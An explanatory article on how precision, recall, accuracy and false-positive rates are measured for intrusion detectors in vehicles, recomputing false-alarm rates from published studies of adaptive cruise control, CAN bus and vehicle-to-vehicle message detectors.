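# Precision and recall in intrusion detectors for autonomous vehicles: what false alarms on normal traffic cost

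## What the detectors watch and what the four scores measure

An intrusion detection system (detector) for a vehicle is a program that labels the vehicle's data as normal or attacked and raises an alarm when the data look tampered with. A modern car contains 70 to 100 small computers, which run everything from the engine to the door locks, and attackers can reach some of them by radio. In the best-known demonstration, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into the entertainment system of a Jeep Cherokee travelling at 70 mph and from there gained control of its steering and brakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) recount the case in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, a survey of 53 detectors. They consider detectors more practical than encryption and other preventive measures because a detector only monitors the vehicle's network, without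 changing its design.

Detectors make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm on normal data. A miss, or false negative, is an attack that raises no alarm. Some detectors that miss almost nothing in tests also flag a good deal of normal driving. These false alarms would be a nuisance in any car, but Meyer, Häckel and colleagues (2021) warn in *Network Anomaly Detection in Cars* that they can cause damage when combined with automatic countermeasures.

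### Three kinds of data

Some detectors watch a vehicle's trajectory, meaning its speed, its acceleration and its gap to the car in front. Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, built one for cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC), a system that sets a car's speed automatically to keep a safe gap to the car ahead. They describe such a car with the equation

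a = f(θ, s, v, Δv)

where a is the acceleration, s the gap, v the car's own speed, Δv the speed of the car ahead minus v, and θ a set of fixed parameters. An attacker can add a random disturbance to a. An attacker can also leave a alone and falsify the sensor readings s and Δv, or merely delay them (by one second, in the simulations). None of this has to cause a crash. The car speeds up and slows down at odd moments, and the cars behind it have to follow suit.

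Ordinary traffic can change the same readings in similar ways. Suppose a car is following another at 40 metres when a third cuts in from the next lane. The measured gap drops to perhaps 15 metres from one reading to the next, and the ACC brakes. An attacker who subtracted 25 metres from the sensor reading would leave almost the same record. Simple limits on the readings do not distinguish the two cases. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) notes that fixed limits on quantities such as speed and brake-pedal use can overstate the risk when the driver has the car under control, and understate it when a dangerous situation stays within the limits.

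Other detectors read the controller area network (CAN) bus, the network a vehicle's control units use to exchange short messages called frames. Each frame carries an identifier and up to eight bytes of data, and frames with the same identifier usually repeat at a fixed rate. An engine controller might send the vehicle's speed every 0.05 seconds. Nothing in a frame proves who sent it. An attacker who floods the bus with extra frames disturbs the timing, which makes the attack easy to spot. In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences the real sender and sends false frames in its place at the usual rate, so only the contents are wrong.

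Verma, Iannacone and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research*, attacked a real car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. In one attack, they sent false and widely differing speeds for the four wheels. The accelerator pedal stopped working, and sometimes the car had to be restarted. Wheel speeds can also differ without an attack, such as when one wheel locks during hard braking on an icy road. The team's attack-free recordings include some unusual but harmless behaviour, such as unbuckling the seatbelt or opening a door while driving. Their dataset, ROAD, is still used, for example in *CANMentor* (2026).

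Vehicles with the right radio equipment also broadcast their position, speed and heading to others within a few hundred metres. A digital signature shows that a message comes from a registered sender, but not that the message is true. Misbehaviour detection checks these messages for false content. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together. The attacker sends a false message that one vehicle is braking, the others respond immediately, and in the worst case they collide.

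One simple check compares the speed a vehicle claims with the distance it has covered since its last message. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, tried it on simulated traffic in Luxembourg and noted that honest vehicles can fail it when they brake for traffic lights. Each vehicle in the simulation sends one message per second. A car that brakes from 15 metres per second, losing 6 metres per second every second, covers 12 metres before its next message, which gives its speed as 9 metres per second. The difference between 12 and 9 is 3, which exceeds the strictest limit they tried, 2.5.

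The European standards body ETSI (2026) defines misbehaviour as sending false or misleading information "either purposefully or unintendedly", so a car that sends the wrong position because its satellite receiver is broken is misbehaving. An alarm about that car is correct under ETSI's definition, but it counts as a false alarm if the detector is meant to find only attackers.

### From data to alarm

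Meyer and colleagues divide detectors into two families. Signature detectors look for the patterns of known attacks and can catch only those. Anomaly detectors compare behaviour with a description of what is normal and flag any departure, so they can also catch new attacks.

Most anomaly detectors learn a description of normal behaviour from recordings. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) used about one hour of attack-free driving. The trained detector then scores each new piece of data by how badly it fits that description. In the detector that Li and colleagues built, a model generates stretches of normal-looking driving and searches for the one closest to the new data, and the score grows with the remaining difference. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set with the help of normal driving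 not used in training.

The score measures how unfamiliar the data are, so a manoeuvre that never came up in the training hour can score as high as an attack. A careful attack can go undetected because its data score as low as those from a quiet stretch of motorway. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) traces both false alarms and missed attacks to inaccuracies in the model of normal behaviour.

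Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. For example, a detector might score five attacked samples at 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and ten normal ones at 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7, where the 7 might be a driver braking hard for a child. The table gives the recall, the share of attacked samples that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate, the share of normal samples that do.

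| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0/10 = 0.00 |
| 4.5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

This pattern holds for any set of scores. Lowering the threshold keeps every existing alarm and can add new ones on both attacked and normal samples, so neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate can fall. In practice both rise, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Hand-written rules involve the same trade-off. In their survey, van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of a limit on the speed a vehicle may claim, which must be high enough to accept messages from real speeding drivers and low enough to stop false ones. An attacker who knows the limit can claim a speed just below it.

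If normal and attack traffic did not overlap, some threshold would catch every attack and raise no false alarms. Meyer and colleagues studied a type of in-car network whose designers fix the timing and size of critical messages in advance. Given a complete specification of those messages, their detector raised no false alarms in simulation. It still could not detect bogus traffic that matched the specification, and nobody can write such a complete specification for how people drive.

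### The scores

Researchers test a detector by running it on data whose right answers they already know and counting four outcomes. Here is an invented test with 200 windows. A window is a short stretch of driving data, say 2 seconds, that the detector judges as one sample.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Normal | 30 false positives (FP) | 120 true negatives (TN) | 150 |
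| Total | 75 | 125 | 200 |

All the usual scores come from these four counts. Papers on detectors commonly report accuracy, precision, recall and F1. They often leave out the false-positive rate, although it most directly measures how a detector handles normal driving.

| Score | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all samples with the correct label | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 165/200 = 0.825 |
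| Precision | share of alarms that are real attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 45/75 = 0.60 |
| Recall | share of attacked samples that raise an alarm | TP / (TP + FN) | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | share of normal samples that raise an alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 30/150 = 0.20 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 1.08/1.50 = 0.72 |

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the 30 false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Of the 75 alarms, 30 (40 percent) are false, so precision is 0.60. The false-positive rate is the share of normal driving windows that the detector flags. It flags 30 of 150, so the rate is 20 percent, not 40 percent.

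F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two than their ordinary average does. In the example, the average is 0.75 and F1 is 0.72, but with a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1.00, the average would be 0.55 and F1 only 0.18. F1 also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so, like precision and recall, it doesn't include true negatives. The 120 normal windows on which the detector correctly raised no alarm affect only the accuracy and the false-positive rate.

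Precision also changes less predictably than recall when the threshold moves. Lowering the threshold usually reduces precision but can sometimes raise it. In the fifteen scores above, a threshold of 6.5 gives three alarms, two of them for real attacks, so precision is 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 catches two more real attacks and adds no false alarms, which raises precision to 0.80.

### What counts as one sample

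All these formulas use counts of samples, and a sample can be a single frame, a window, a vehicle or a whole trip. Li and colleagues classify windows of 2 to 12 seconds. Detectors on the CAN bus may classify single frames or windows of many frames, and the choice changes the scores even when the detector stays the same.

Suppose one second of CAN traffic holds 2,000 frames, an attacker has added 20 false ones, and the detector flags 5 of those 20. Counted by frames, its recall is 0.25. *STATGRAPH* (2023) labels a window as attacked if it contains both normal and attack frames. If the whole second is one window and one flagged frame is enough for an alarm, recall is 1.00. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) points out that scoring by windows can inflate a detector's apparent performance, and this is one way it can happen. Scoring by windows can also raise the false-positive rate. If the detector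 wrongly flagged one frame in every normal second, its false-positive rate would be 0.05 percent by frames and 100 percent by windows.

A rate per sample is also hard to relate to daily use until it is converted into time. For a message that a car sends every 100 milliseconds, Meyer and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent means one false alarm every 2.8 hours on average. With 50 such messages, it would be about one every three minutes. For a detector that judges consecutive 2-second windows, the same rate means one false alarm in about 56 hours. A detector that flags 1 percent of normal 2-second windows raises about nine false alarms in half an hour, so nearly every trip of that length will contain at least one unless they bunch together.

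Messages between vehicles also complicate scoring, because many vehicles may receive the same false message. Van der Heijden and colleagues counted every reception in the VeReMi tests as a separate decision, so a false message that reached 30 vehicles counted 30 times. Counting each message once would ignore how many vehicles it reached, and counting by vehicle would ignore how much contact the vehicles had with one another. The researchers thought counting receptions gave the best overall picture, but they kept the labels needed to count the other ways.

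Scores for different units therefore cannot be compared. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of test data for industrial control systems, likewise notes that detectors that judge packets, flows or records work from different evidence and are not equivalent even when their scores are identical.

The scores depend on the labels as well as the unit. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), which deals with attacks on ordinary computers, scored the same saved alarms from one detector against two published sets of labels. Precision was 0.944 with one set and below 0.001 with the other.

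The base rate is the share of samples that are actually attacked, and it depends on the test data rather than the detector. In the invented test it is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. In VeReMi each vehicle had a 10, 20 or 30 percent chance of being an attacker, depending on the simulation. These rates were chosen for testing and are far higher than any a driver would meet on the road.

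## Simulated traffic: a detector with perfect recall that flags a quarter of normal driving

Li and colleagues tested their detector for ACC cars entirely in simulated traffic. Its recall was 1.00 for every kind of attack they tried, but 15 to 25 percent of its alarms were false. They published these results as a preprint in October 2023. The same four researchers later presented a conference paper, *Can cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles be effectively detected?* (2024), and published a journal version of the preprint, *Detecting Subtle Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles* (2025). Both papers used the same three kinds of attack and the same kind of detector as the preprint.

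Li and colleagues did not include the false-positive rate in their preprint, but the scores they reported imply that the detector flagged roughly a quarter of normal driving.

### Twenty cars on a ring

Li and colleagues lacked recordings of real traffic with many ACC cars, so they simulated it. Twenty cars, ten with ACC and ten with human drivers, drive round a single-lane ring 200 metres long. On a ring, every car follows another, and traffic jams can form without an entrance or exit to disturb the flow. The cars start from rest, equally spaced, and a small random disturbance to one car makes the traffic uneven.

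Each car's acceleration comes from the intelligent driver model, a widely used formula for how one car follows another:

a = α × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²]

g = η + τv − vΔv / (2√(αβ))

Here s is again the gap, v is the car's own speed and Δv is the speed of the car ahead minus v. On an empty road the car accelerates at up to α and eases off as it nears its desired speed v₀, and δ controls how abruptly it does so. The target gap g is a standstill gap η, plus a time gap τ multiplied by the speed, plus a last term that lengthens g when the car is closing in on the one ahead. β is a comfortable braking rate. For ACC cars, Li and colleagues used values from field experiments, including a standstill gap of 6.3 metres and a time gap of 2.2 seconds. Their human drivers follow more closely, at 3.4 metres and 1.26 seconds.

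The formula shows how a false reading changes a car's behaviour. An ACC car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at the same speed aims for a gap of 6.3 + 2.2 × 10 = 28.3 metres. If the real gap is 30 metres, it accelerates gently, at 0.07 metres per second squared. If an attacker makes the sensor report 25 metres, the acceleration becomes −0.17 metres per second squared and the car slows down.

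Each simulation contained one kind of attack, on five of the ten ACC cars:

- In the acceleration attack, the random disturbance comes from a normal distribution that Li and colleagues write as N(0, 5). They do not say whether 5 is the variance or the standard deviation, so a typical disturbance is either 2.2 or 5 metres per second squared, before physical limits cap it. Both are large for an ACC car whose own formula never gives more than 0.6.
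- In the sensor attack, random numbers from the same distribution distort the measured gap and the measured speed difference.
- In the delay attack, both measurements arrive late for 50 seconds.

The acceleration attack disturbed traffic the most. It lowered the average speed of all twenty cars. With only ACC cars on the ring, it cut the maximum flow to about 750 cars an hour, from 1,250 or 1,100 without attacks (the preprint contains both figures). The sensor and delay attacks hardly changed the flow, although they could bring cars very close together.

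### How the detector reaches a decision

The detector uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an invented stretch of driving, with a speed, a gap and an acceleration for each moment. The discriminator receives either an invented stretch or a genuine one from the attack-free simulation, and estimates the probability that it is genuine. The networks train in alternating steps until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. The generator can then produce convincing normal driving, but it should be bad at producing driving under attack, because its training included none.

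To judge a new window x, the detector looks for the z whose output, G(z), comes closest to x. There is no formula for running the generator backwards. The detector therefore starts from a random z, measures the difference, adjusts z to reduce it, and repeats. It measures the difference in two ways:

L_R = Σ |x − G(z)|

L_D = Σ |h(x) − h(G(z))|

The residual loss, L_R, adds up the differences between the readings themselves. At 30 readings a second, a 2-second window holds 60 values each for speed, gap and acceleration, so the sum has 180 terms. The discrimination loss, L_D, compares features of the two windows, h, which the discriminator computes in one of its inner layers. These features can capture patterns across many readings that a reading-by-reading comparison would overlook. The final score is a weighted sum, with a weight w that Li and colleagues chose by trial:

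L = (1 − w) × L_R + w × L_D

A normal window can also score high if the generator imitates that kind of driving badly, or if the search ends on a poor match.

Li and colleagues set the threshold by scoring a small set of unseen normal windows, but they do not say what share they allowed above it. *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Lebaku, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that predict the positions of ten simulated cars over the next five seconds and raise an alarm if the total error is too large. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the errors on normal driving, so one normal sample in 20 exceeds it by design. The paper reports neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. If new normal driving resembles the driving used to set the threshold, the false-positive rate should be near 5 percent, and the GAN detector's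 was several times higher.

### The false-positive rate behind the scores

For 2-second windows, Li and colleagues reported an accuracy of 86 percent, a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 1.00. Suppose the test contained 100 windows:

1. An accuracy of 86 percent means the detector labelled 14 windows wrongly.
2. A recall of 1.00 means it missed no attacks, so all 14 errors were false alarms.
3. A precision of 0.78 means false alarms made up 22 percent of all alarms. There were therefore 14/0.22 alarms, or about 64.
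4. The other 50 alarms were for real attacks. Since the detector missed none, 50 of the 100 windows were attacked and 50 were normal.
5. The detector flagged 14 of the 50 normal windows, which is 28 percent.

The published scores are rounded, so the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 31 percent. A sample plot in the preprint shows 200 attacked and 200 normal windows, which is also consistent with an even split. With an even split and perfect recall, the false-positive rate is twice the error rate, or 2 × (1 − accuracy).

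The table applies this to all six window lengths. Recall was 1.00 at every length. The last column assumes that the detector judges consecutive, non-overlapping windows.

| Window | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate (derived) | False alarms per hour of normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 86% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 28% | about 500 |
| 4 s | 88% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 24% | about 220 |
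| 6 s | 91% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 18% | about 110 |
| 8 s | 86% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 28% | about 130 |
| 10 s | 85% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 30% | about 110 |
| 12 s | 88% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 24% | about 70 |

With 2-second windows, the detector raises more than eight false alarms per minute of normal driving, though several in a row might look like one long alarm to a driver. A car that braked throughout every flagged window would brake for about 17 seconds of each minute. The precision of 0.78 also depends on half the test windows being attacked, and it would be far lower on roads where attacks are rare.

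The 6-second windows gave the best scores, but the rate shows no clear trend with window length, falling from 28 to 18 percent and then rising to 30. Each length needs its own trained network, and Li and colleagues report only one result for each, so some of the variation may come from chance differences in training. If the 6-second version is chosen because it did best in this test, it will probably do somewhat worse in the next one. It also needs six seconds of data before it can produce a result, three times as long as the 2-second version.

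The preprint has a separate row for each kind of attack at each length, 18 rows in all, but most of them repeat. At 2 seconds, for example, the scores for the acceleration, sensor and delay attacks are identical to the last digit, even though the attacks disturb traffic very differently. The detector caught all of these attacks, for a recall of 1.00, so its only errors were false alarms, which come from normal windows and don't depend on the attack. If Li and colleagues tested each attack alongside the same normal windows, with the same threshold, the three sets of scores had to agree.

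The one exception is the sensor attack at 8 seconds, where accuracy is 84 percent and precision is 0.75, which implies a false-positive rate of about 32 percent instead of 28. Recall is still 1.00, so the difference must come from the normal windows, their number relative to the attacked ones, or the threshold. Li and colleagues do not comment on it. The other 17 rows amount to six measurements of how the detector handles normal driving.

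### Comparison with weaker detectors and a constant alarm

Li and colleagues compared their detector, run on 2-second windows, with two others. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses data, tries to reconstruct them, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The other was GAN-LSTM, an earlier design from the same group, which Li, Shang and colleagues presented in 2022 in *Detecting Stealthy Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles via Generative Adversarial Networks*. It also trains a generator against a discriminator, but uses a network that reads a series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

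The table adds the false-positive rates, again calculated from the published scores, and an alarm that always sounds, which Li and colleagues did not test. On a test set where half the windows are attacked, this alarm catches every attack but also flags every normal window.

| Detector | Attack | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant alarm | any | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 100% |
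| Autoencoder | all three | 61% | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GAN-LSTM | acceleration | 66% | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 49% |
| GAN-LSTM | sensor | 75% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 50% |
| GAN-LSTM | delay | 66% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 48% |
| Li and colleagues, 2 s | all three | 86% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 28% |

The autoencoder, with an F1 of 0.72, is not much better than the constant alarm, which would get 0.67. The autoencoder's whole advantage comes from not flagging 22 percent of normal windows.

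The GAN-LSTM results are a useful check on the arithmetic. Recall varies from 0.80 to 1.00 across the three tests, and accuracy and precision vary with it, but the derived false-positive rate is close to 50 percent each time, as expected if all three tests used the same normal windows.

Li and colleagues conclude that their detector finds "the vast majority of attacks with only a few misclassifications". With 2-second windows, it misclassified 14 percent of windows, all of them normal driving, so "a few" is hard to accept as a description of how the detector would behave in a car. The phrase is fairer as a comparison with the other detectors, since the autoencoder got 39 percent of windows wrong and GAN-LSTM 25 to 34 percent. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the lower precision means the detector could mistake some normal traffic for attacks, but they don't report how much in the preprint.

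### How perfect the recall was

The sample plot of 400 windows raises a small doubt about the recall. Li and colleagues note that some of the attacked windows in it score below the threshold, which makes them misses. A recall that rounds to 1.00 allows at most one miss per 200 attacked windows on average, so a plot with 200 of them should show one or none. The full test used thousands of windows, and the plotted ones may be an unlucky sample. It is safer to say that the detector caught "nearly all" attacked windows than "all" of them, and the researchers themselves write "the vast majority".

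A bigger reservation is that they tested each attack at only one strength. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2023) tested several in *Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. In their main attack, false satellite signals make a self-driving car misjudge its position, so that it drifts sideways off the road. Their detector missed 1 of 27 such attacks at full strength, 2 of 27 at half strength and 10 of 27 at a fifth. The weakest attacks moved the car only about 18 centimetres, which would leave it in its lane, so these misses may not matter much. But recall clearly depends on the strength of the attack. Random disturbances larger than anything the ACC would produce itself are probably among the easier attacks to detect. The delay attack is subtler, so the recall of 1.00 is more impressive there.

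### Other detectors for vehicle trajectories

A detector can achieve high recall in simulation with fewer false alarms. In *Modeling and Detecting Falsified Vehicle Trajectories Under Data Spoofing Attacks*, Ying, Feng and colleagues (2024) simulated a road with a traffic light and two attacks. In one, a car broadcasts messages that understate its speed, which keeps the traffic light green too long. The other is a simplified version of the sideways drift. They described each trajectory with up to 13 features, such as its average speed and how much its rate of turning varied, and trained three standard classifiers on both normal and attacked driving.

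The test contained 203 normal and 145 attacked trajectories. A support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two groups of data, flagged 7 normal trajectories (3.4 percent) and missed 1 attack. A decision tree and a random forest, which combines many such trees, made no errors. The table in the original paper gives their false alarm rate as 203/203, a misprint that a poster of the same title corrects to 0/203. With no false alarms in 203 trajectories, their true false alarm rate is probably below about 1.5 percent.

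These classifiers had two advantages over the GAN detector. They trained on the attacks they then had to find, whereas the GAN learned only from normal driving. They also judged each trajectory after it was complete, so they could use all of it but could not have warned anyone in time. Their scores count whole trajectories, while the GAN detector's count short windows, so the two false-positive rates are not directly comparable.

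Ying and colleagues also tested the three classifiers on six attacks that were not in their training data, and all three caught every one of the 2,957 trajectories. This is good evidence that they can recognise new attacks, but this second test contained no normal trajectories, so it could not measure false alarms. A detector that flagged everything would have had the same perfect score.

The same gap appears in a much more recent system for ACC cars. *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program that takes over a car's speed when the car's behaviour stops making sense. Its corresponding author, Li, was first author on the 2023 preprint, and two of the six attacks in its test are the acceleration and sensor attacks from that preprint.

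TRACER detects attacks using the intelligent driver model rather than a neural network. It uses the model to calculate how strongly the car's acceleration should respond to small changes in the gap, the speed difference and its own speed. The researchers recorded the smallest and largest value of each of these three sensitivities during attack-free simulations. Any later value outside its recorded range triggers the recovery program.

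The trigger fired in all ten simulated episodes of each of the six attacks. For five attacks, it fired within 0.1 seconds. For the sixth, which freezes the speed reading that the ACC receives, it took 8.7 seconds on average, because in steady traffic the frozen value is nearly right at first and the error grows slowly.

Yang, Liu and colleagues do not report how often the trigger fires when there is no attack. A trigger that fired constantly would also have caught all 60 episodes, with no delay. The slow response to the frozen speed reading is indirect evidence that this trigger is much better than that, since it went several seconds at a time without firing while the car was driving almost normally. It cannot fire on the runs that supplied the ranges, because every value in those runs lies between the smallest and the largest. A long series of new attack-free runs, preferably with real cars,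 would show how often it raises false alarms. The researchers say that TRACER still needs validation on real ACC systems.

### What simulated normal traffic leaves out

On the simulated ring road, all ten ACC cars share one set of parameters and all ten human drivers share another, so "normal" traffic includes only two ways of driving. No car changes lanes, cuts in or stops at a light, there are no hills, and the readings contain no measurement errors. Stern, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same 20-car model and parameters in *Assessing the energy impacts of cyberattacks on low-level automated vehicles*. They note that none of their simulations included a collision and that their attacks are not necessarily modelled on real ones.

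The ring is also crowded, with twenty cars on 200 metres. That is 100 cars per kilometre, twice the density that Stern and colleagues chose to represent congestion. At that density, the two kinds of driver can keep their preferred gaps only if everyone moves at about 3 metres per second, or 11 kilometres per hour. Li and colleagues also simulated rings of other lengths to measure traffic flow, and they do not say which runs they used to train and test the detector. If they used the 200-metre ring, they trained and tested it only on congested traffic.

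This simplicity makes the 28 percent false alarm rate more worrying. The normal windows in the test came from the same kind of simulation as those in training, so unfamiliar roads or unusual drivers cannot explain the false alarms. The threshold and the quality of the generator's imitations are more likely causes. Real traffic is more varied, so the rate would probably rise if the threshold stayed the same. Training on real driving and raising the threshold might lower it, but these results don't show how many attacks the detector would then miss.

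Yang, Ying and colleagues inserted simulated attacks into recordings of real vehicles and tested whether their detector could tell the attacks from normal driving. On recordings from a car in city and motorway traffic, it flagged 2 of 23 normal trajectories. With so few trajectories, the true rate could be between about 1 and 28 percent. The detector compares a car's path with the direction of the road, and the researchers traced one false alarm to a free online map that had the direction slightly wrong.

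Their other recordings came from roadside sensors at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. When the detector judged complete trajectories, it flagged 1 of 252 normal ones and missed 5 of 243 attacks. When it checked every 0.4 seconds while the car was still moving, it flagged 2 normal trajectories and missed no attacks. (The paper gives the false-positive rates as 0.004 and 0.008 percent, but 1 and 2 out of 252 are 0.4 and 0.8 percent.) These differences are small but in the expected direction, since a detector that checks repeatedly has more chances to raise both correct and false alarms. One of the false alarms was for a driver who covered 12.7 metres in 3.6 seconds, an average of 3.5 metres per second, which is rare at that roundabout.

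## Recorded data: tests on in-vehicle networks and messages between vehicles

Researchers have published recordings from real cars for testing detectors that read a vehicle's internal network. Tests of detectors that check messages between vehicles mostly use a shared, simulated dataset. Many researchers, however, have not used shared datasets. Verma and colleagues cite a review of 65 papers on anomaly detection in connected vehicles. Of those papers, 37 used simulated data and only 4 compared the new detector with an existing one.

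### High accuracy without a single detection

Liu and colleagues rebuilt the detectors from 17 published papers and ran them on the same data. They produced the data by attacking a network on a test bench. The network used the electronics of a 2014 Toyota Corolla and had three control units and 23 kinds of frame. The share of attack frames ranged from 1.3 percent for attacks with diagnostic messages to 37.5 percent for an attack that fills the bus with extra frames.

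Garages use diagnostic messages to query or control a car's electronics. In one attack, Liu and colleagues copied a control command from a garage tool and sent it every 20 milliseconds. A detector that looks for changes in the timing of each identifier had an accuracy of 1 on the diagnostic attacks, but its precision, recall and F1 were all zero.

A detector that never raises an alarm gets almost the same scores. The recording of the copied command has 524,640 normal frames and 6,826 attack frames:

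- Accuracy is 524,640/531,466, or 0.987, because every normal frame has the correct label.
- Recall is 0/6,826, or 0.
- Precision is 0/0, which has no value, but software commonly enters 0.
- F1 is also 0, because there are no true positives.

A detector that misses any attack cannot have an accuracy of exactly 1, so the published figure is presumably rounded. The detector failed because diagnostic messages have no regular timing to compare with. It also scored zero on precision, recall and F1 for the masquerade attack, which leaves the timing unchanged. Attack frames made up 2.0 percent of that recording, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 0.98.

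Liu and colleagues also recorded harmless diagnostic messages with no attacks. This recording is a useful test of false alarms because a visit to the garage produces unusual but normal traffic. But a detector that never raises an alarm would also pass, so the result is only meaningful alongside the detector's recall on malicious diagnostic messages.

The comparison probably overstates how well some of the detectors perform. When a paper didn't specify a setting, Liu and colleagues chose the best value for each recording separately, but a detector in a car has to use the same settings in all conditions. The normal frames are also limited in what they can show, because they were recorded from real car electronics on a bench, with nobody driving.

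### False alarms per minute

A CAN bus that carries 2,000 frames a second carries 7.2 million an hour. A false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would give 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.000014 percent.

The ROAD dataset, which Verma and colleagues recorded from one car, allows a calculation of this kind with real frames. It has about three hours of attack-free data, of which 108 minutes come from the dynamometer and only 71 minutes from the road. It also has 33 recordings of attacks, which last about 28 minutes in total. The researchers checked that the attacks physically affected the car.

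*Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark* (Blevins, Moriano and colleagues, 2021) tested four detectors on the ROAD attacks that add frames to the bus. The best one raises an alarm if the last six frames with the same identifier arrived in less than 3.5 times the normal gap between frames, instead of the usual five. It had a precision of 98.6 percent and a recall of 99.2 percent. Two detectors that used more elaborate statistics to estimate how likely each gap was had F1 scores of only 0.26 and 0.28.

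The test data contained 1,588,263 frames, of which 61,516 (3.9 percent) were attacks, and lasted about 12.3 minutes. The number of false alarms follows from the scores:

1. With a recall of 99.2 percent, the detector caught about 61,020 attack frames.
2. With a precision of 98.6 percent, those were part of about 61,890 alarms.
3. The difference, about 870, is the number of false alarms.

That is about 70 false alarms a minute, or 4,200 an hour, even though the detector flagged less than 0.06 percent of normal frames. Blevins and colleagues give a much higher figure of 1,821 alerts a minute because they multiplied 1.4 percent, the share of alarms that are false, by all 1.6 million frames. Their conclusion still holds, because more than one false alarm a second is far too many for a driver.

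The normal frames in this test come from recordings that also contain attacks, and an added frame disturbs the timing of the real frame after it. Some of the 870 false alarms may therefore be side effects of attacks, and the rate in undisturbed driving could be lower. On the other hand, Blevins and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data, which a carmaker could not do. They trained on the dynamometer recordings and did not use the 71 minutes of road driving. Running the detector on that data would have measured its false alarms on the road directly.

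Few papers convert their results into alarms per minute or hour, though doing so is easy. *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data*, the journal version of the ROAD paper, describes a later comparison of six detectors on ROAD. The comparison used ten measures, including training time, precision, recall and several combined scores, but not alarms per hour. *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (Sharmin, Mansor and colleagues, 2024) does list a low false-positive rate among the basic requirements, to avoid "an impractically large number of false alarms".

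### Unfamiliar cars and unfamiliar attacks

ROAD contains data from one car, and the identifiers and data in frames vary between models. *can-train-and-test* (Lampe and Meng, 2023) covers four vehicles: a Chevrolet Impala, Traverse and Silverado, and a Subaru Forester. Six people of different ages drove them on the road. The raw recordings contain 91.8 million attack-free frames, more than half of them from the Traverse. Lampe and Meng do not give the total recording time, but at 2,000 frames a second it would be about 13 hours.

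Some of the recorded data comes from stationary cars in accessory mode, with the engine off. Many control units are asleep in this mode, so the bus carries far fewer frames. Lampe and Meng expect a detector trained only on driving data to raise "a barrage of false positives" when the car is in accessory mode.

They split their data so that a detector can be trained on some cars and attacks and tested on others. The table shows one of their 18 detectors, Extra Trees, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had the best F1 on cars and attacks seen in training among the detectors whose published scores count only attacks as positives. The attack shares are calculated from the published scores.

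| Test | Attack frames | Accuracy if silent | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar car, familiar attacks | 1.1% | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| New car, familiar attacks | 2.6% | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar car, new attacks | 0.2% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| New car, new attacks | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the new car with familiar attacks, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the detector caught no attacks. Its accuracy was slightly below that of a detector that never raises an alarm, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.05 percent of normal frames. At 2,000 frames a second, that is more than 3,000 false alarms an hour. Even on the familiar car, its false-positive rate works out to about 0.075 percent, or 5,400 false alarms an hour.

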